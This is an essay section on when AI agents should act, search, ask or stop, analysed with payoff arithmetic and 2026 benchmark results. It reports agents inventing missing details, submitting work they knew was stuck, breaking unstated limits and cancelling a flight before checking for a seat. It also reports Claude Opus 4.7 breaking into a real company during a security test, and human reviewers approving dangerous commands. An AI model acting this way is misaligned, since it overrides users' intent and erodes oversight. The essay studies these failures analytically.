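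The choice of penalty can reverse which gate looks best. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, had models answer and state their confidence after zero, one, two and three rounds of retrieval. An agent stopped retrieving and answered once its confidence reached 0.7, and gave no answer if it was still below 0.7 after three rounds. Chhikara compared the models' raw confidence with a version rescaled to match how often they had been right on other questions before any retrieval. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's results on MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that need several facts. The scores are calculated from the reported percentages, with one point for each right answer per 100 questions and no deduction for retrieval.

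| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, 1 point off per wrong answer | Score, 4 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 45.6 | 45.8 | 8.6 | 45.6 | −0.2 | −137.6 |
| Rescaled confidence | 28.9 | 7.1 | 64.0 | 28.9 | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Always retrieve three times | 61.7 | 38.3 | 0 | 61.7 | 23.4 | −91.5 |

A benchmark that didn't penalise wrong answers would rank the agent with rescaled confidence last, although it gave by far the fewest wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses four points, it is the only agent that does better than declining every question, and it does only slightly better. Always retrieving looks strong here partly because Chhikara built the retrieval rounds to include the passages that support the answer, which a real search engine often wouldn't find.

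The rescaling also became less accurate as the agent gathered evidence. It improved calibration after one and two rounds of retrieval, but after three, the rescaled confidence was less well calibrated than the raw confidence for all three models tested. A gate calibrated on questions answered without retrieval may therefore not stay calibrated once the agent starts searching.

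## What this means for agents that act without supervision

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools that can change things as well as look them up. A wrong answer about the capital of Australia does little harm if the reader checks it, but checking is too late once an agent has deleted the wrong folder. Early mistakes also carry into later steps. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten go right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). An agent also can't use a search engine to find out which of two files its user meant, so getting help often means interrupting a person.

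### A threshold of 99%

In the payoff rule from the first section, a large L represents a serious mistake. Suppose the right action is worth B = 1 and the wrong one loses L = 99, with q = 0.95 and c = 0.1 as before. Searching and then acting has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 99 − 0.1 = −4.1, which is worse than doing nothing. Acting without a search has an expected payoff of 100p − 99, which is negative when p is below 0.99. In that case, the agent should stop or ask a person.

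Comparing only searching and acting would be misleading here. Acting scores better than searching when the agent's confidence is above 0.95 − 0.1/100 = 0.949, so an agent that is 96% sure does better by acting, but it still loses 3 points on average.

Searching can be worthwhile if the agent can still stop afterwards. Suppose half of all searches leave it 99.9% sure and the other half 90.1% sure, which averages to the same 95%. If it acts only when it is 99.9% sure, searching is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.35. Asking a person is better than stopping only if acting on their answer is right more than 99% of the time, by a large enough margin to make up for the interruption. People can usually meet that standard on questions about their own wishes, but not always on technical ones.

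A familiarity signal that works well for trivia can fail badly at this threshold. If it selects 100 requests with well-known terms and the model gets 95 right, answering all 100 earns 95 − 5 = 90 points in a quiz that deducts one point per mistake. If each mistake loses 99 points instead, the total is 95 − 495 = −400. To avoid that loss, the agent needs another way to find the five requests it would get wrong, because their terms are as familiar as the rest. Real signals can be much weaker. In Brzezinka's test, Bielik-11B was right about only 68% of the most popular names.

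### Calling, asking and admitting inability

An agent that shouldn't call a tool still has to choose what to do instead. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), the benchmark used in the timing experiments, scores asking a follow-up question separately from admitting inability. It includes two altered versions of requests that a listed tool could handle. One leaves out a detail the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. The other asks for something related that no listed tool can provide, such as a student's grades when the tool only retrieves student records.

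Every request needs a tool, so a direct answer always counts as invented. Esakkiraja and colleagues, however, list direct answers as correct for about 12% of the examples, which doesn't match the published test. The table is calculated from the counts for three models, one of them before and after extra training.

| Model | Called when it should | Asked when a detail was missing | Invented the detail and called | Admitted inability when no tool fitted |
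|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 4% | 95% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 64% | 34% | 4% |
| Minitron 8B, before | 97% | 27% | 69% | 17% |
| Minitron 8B, after | 77% | 64% | 24% | 66% |

When no tool fitted the request, Qwen asked a follow-up question 46% of the time. A test that only checked for unwanted calls would count those questions as successes, even though the user would be supplying details for a task the agent couldn't do.

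The extra training on pairs of right and wrong responses made Minitron much better at asking questions and admitting inability, but it also made the model miss about a fifth of the tool calls it used to make correctly. That may be a good tradeoff for an agent that can do serious damage.

### Asking for missing information

These models are old, but newer ones also ask for clarification too rarely. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps in the information provided. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about one of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had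 to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%, and no model solved more than 9.4% of the software tasks.

The pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because an agent that misses a single gap fails the task. Opus filled 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and at that rate an agent would fill every gap in a four-gap task only 14% of the time. But the lowest rate among the other models was just 14% of the gaps.

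When Opus could read the request but not explore the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Most of the gaps became visible only during the work. Opus also sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, much like the search agents that judged a tool useless and kept using it.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each that didn't. They also rewarded it for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and training on software tasks helped with database tasks, although each test used only 30 tasks.

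*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested more recent agents on tasks in which users left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that asked for information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the agents' 609 questions, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. So the agents need to ask more often, and to ask more about what the user left out.

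A correct result can hide the fact that an agent guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents chose the right item after an unclear request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request.

An agent may also have no sign that anything is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions made vague or left out, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear, agents completed far fewer tasks. When the limits on what they could do were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected those limits fell by 73.0 points. Completing a task is therefore poor evidence that an agent stayed within its limits. The result doesn't show that the agents were careless, because some of them broke rules that nobody had told them.

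### Asking for permission

An agent can know every relevant fact and still need approval. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, many in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether a file would be moved to the Trash or permanently deleted. The models acted without asking less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model.

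The models responded to the danger when they judged a proposed action, but all ten asked for approval less often when they had to carry out the task themselves using tools. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The version with tools didn't show the proposed action, so some models may have chosen a safer one that needed no approval.

Pochampally also wrote a three-line rule that looked for risky words, to show that a high score needn't reflect good judgement. The rule, written after Pochampally had seen the scenarios, agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 main pairs. A familiarity gate could likewise do well on typical requests while missing the one detail that makes an action dangerous.

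The timing of an agent's decision to stop also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs, while an agent that always acted would score 0%. Some agents recognised the problem only after doing the damage. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat existed.

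In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never questioned that assumption. Anthropic describes the behaviour as reckless. The assessment doesn't show that familiarity was the cause, though the matching name makes it a tempting explanation.

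### How a robot can decide when to ask

An early attempt to set the threshold for asking systematically came from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, it should ask which. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a list of plausible options:

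1. Collect 400 example situations. In each, a language model proposes several actions and gives each a score, and a person marks the right one.
2. Choose a success rate, such as 85%, and find the highest score threshold that the right action meets in slightly more than 85% of the examples. With 400 examples, the basic method requires 341.
3. In a new situation, keep every action that scores at least that much.
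4. If exactly one action remains, do it. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

With a threshold of 0.2, if the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl scores 0.35, both exceed the threshold and the robot asks which to use. If they score 0.90 and 0.05, it uses the plastic bowl.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the examples show how high the right action tends to score. A model with poor scores asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, a robot using Google's PaLM 2 asked for help 67% of the time. With GPT-3.5, it would have needed help 86% of the time.

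The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the examples, that people answer correctly, and that the robot can see the objects and carry out its plan. In the kitchen, its plans were right 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of the tasks.

The guarantee also applies to all situations together, not separately to those where the robot acts alone. Suppose the target success rate is 99% and the robot asks for help in two-thirds of situations. All the permitted failures could fall in the remaining third, where the failure rate would be 3%, which is too high for the payoff example above.

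A 99% success target also needs more examples than the 400 Ren and colleagues used. They wanted 99% confidence that their examples weren't unusually easy. At that confidence level, even if the right action met the threshold in all 400, they could guarantee only about 98.9% success. Guaranteeing 99% takes at least 459 examples.

### Fast gates before an action

Gates based on a model's activations need very little computation, so a developer can run one before every action an agent takes. They can also block an irreversible action before it happens. Sun and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues each trained probes that made useful predictions before the model had written a word.

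But a gate can only use information the agent already has. In 97 of the 263 pairs in Liu and colleagues' test, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had used a tool. Running the gate again before each action helps in those cases, but it doesn't help the agent follow a rule that nobody has mentioned.

A familiarity gate also misses facts that have changed, since PayPal is just as familiar to the model after the company replaces its chief executive. It is hard to know how well a gate works on rare subjects, because its training sample contains few of them and good results on common requests can hide the failures. Gates often get worse on new kinds of question, and updating the model can damage its self-assessment, so developers would have to retest the gates after each change.

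These weaknesses matter less if the gate can only add checks. An agent could stop whenever the gate detects a problem, but still verify irreversible actions when it detects none. A false alarm then wastes some time. If the gate can waive checks, a group of actions that are right 95% of the time loses 4 points per action in the example above.

### When people approve without reading

If an agent asks a person to approve every action, the person may get too many requests and stop reading them. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, which proves little by itself because most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic therefore also paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only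 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But other research supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond their instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking permission.

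The payoff example shows how much a reviewer's attention matters. Suppose an agent's actions are right 95% of the time, and the reviewer never blocks a right one. Without review, each action loses 4 points on average. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the mistakes only reduces the average loss to 3.3 points, even if interrupting the agent loses no points. The reviewer would have to catch about 81% of the mistakes for the actions to break even.

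Users can approve fewer actions individually without supervising an agent less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

People also seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Users of the coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully. Still, an agent could ask users to approve its plan, and after that only actions that are hard to undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.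 At that rate, an agent that could recognize irreversible actions would ask for approval of about eight of every 1,000 actions.
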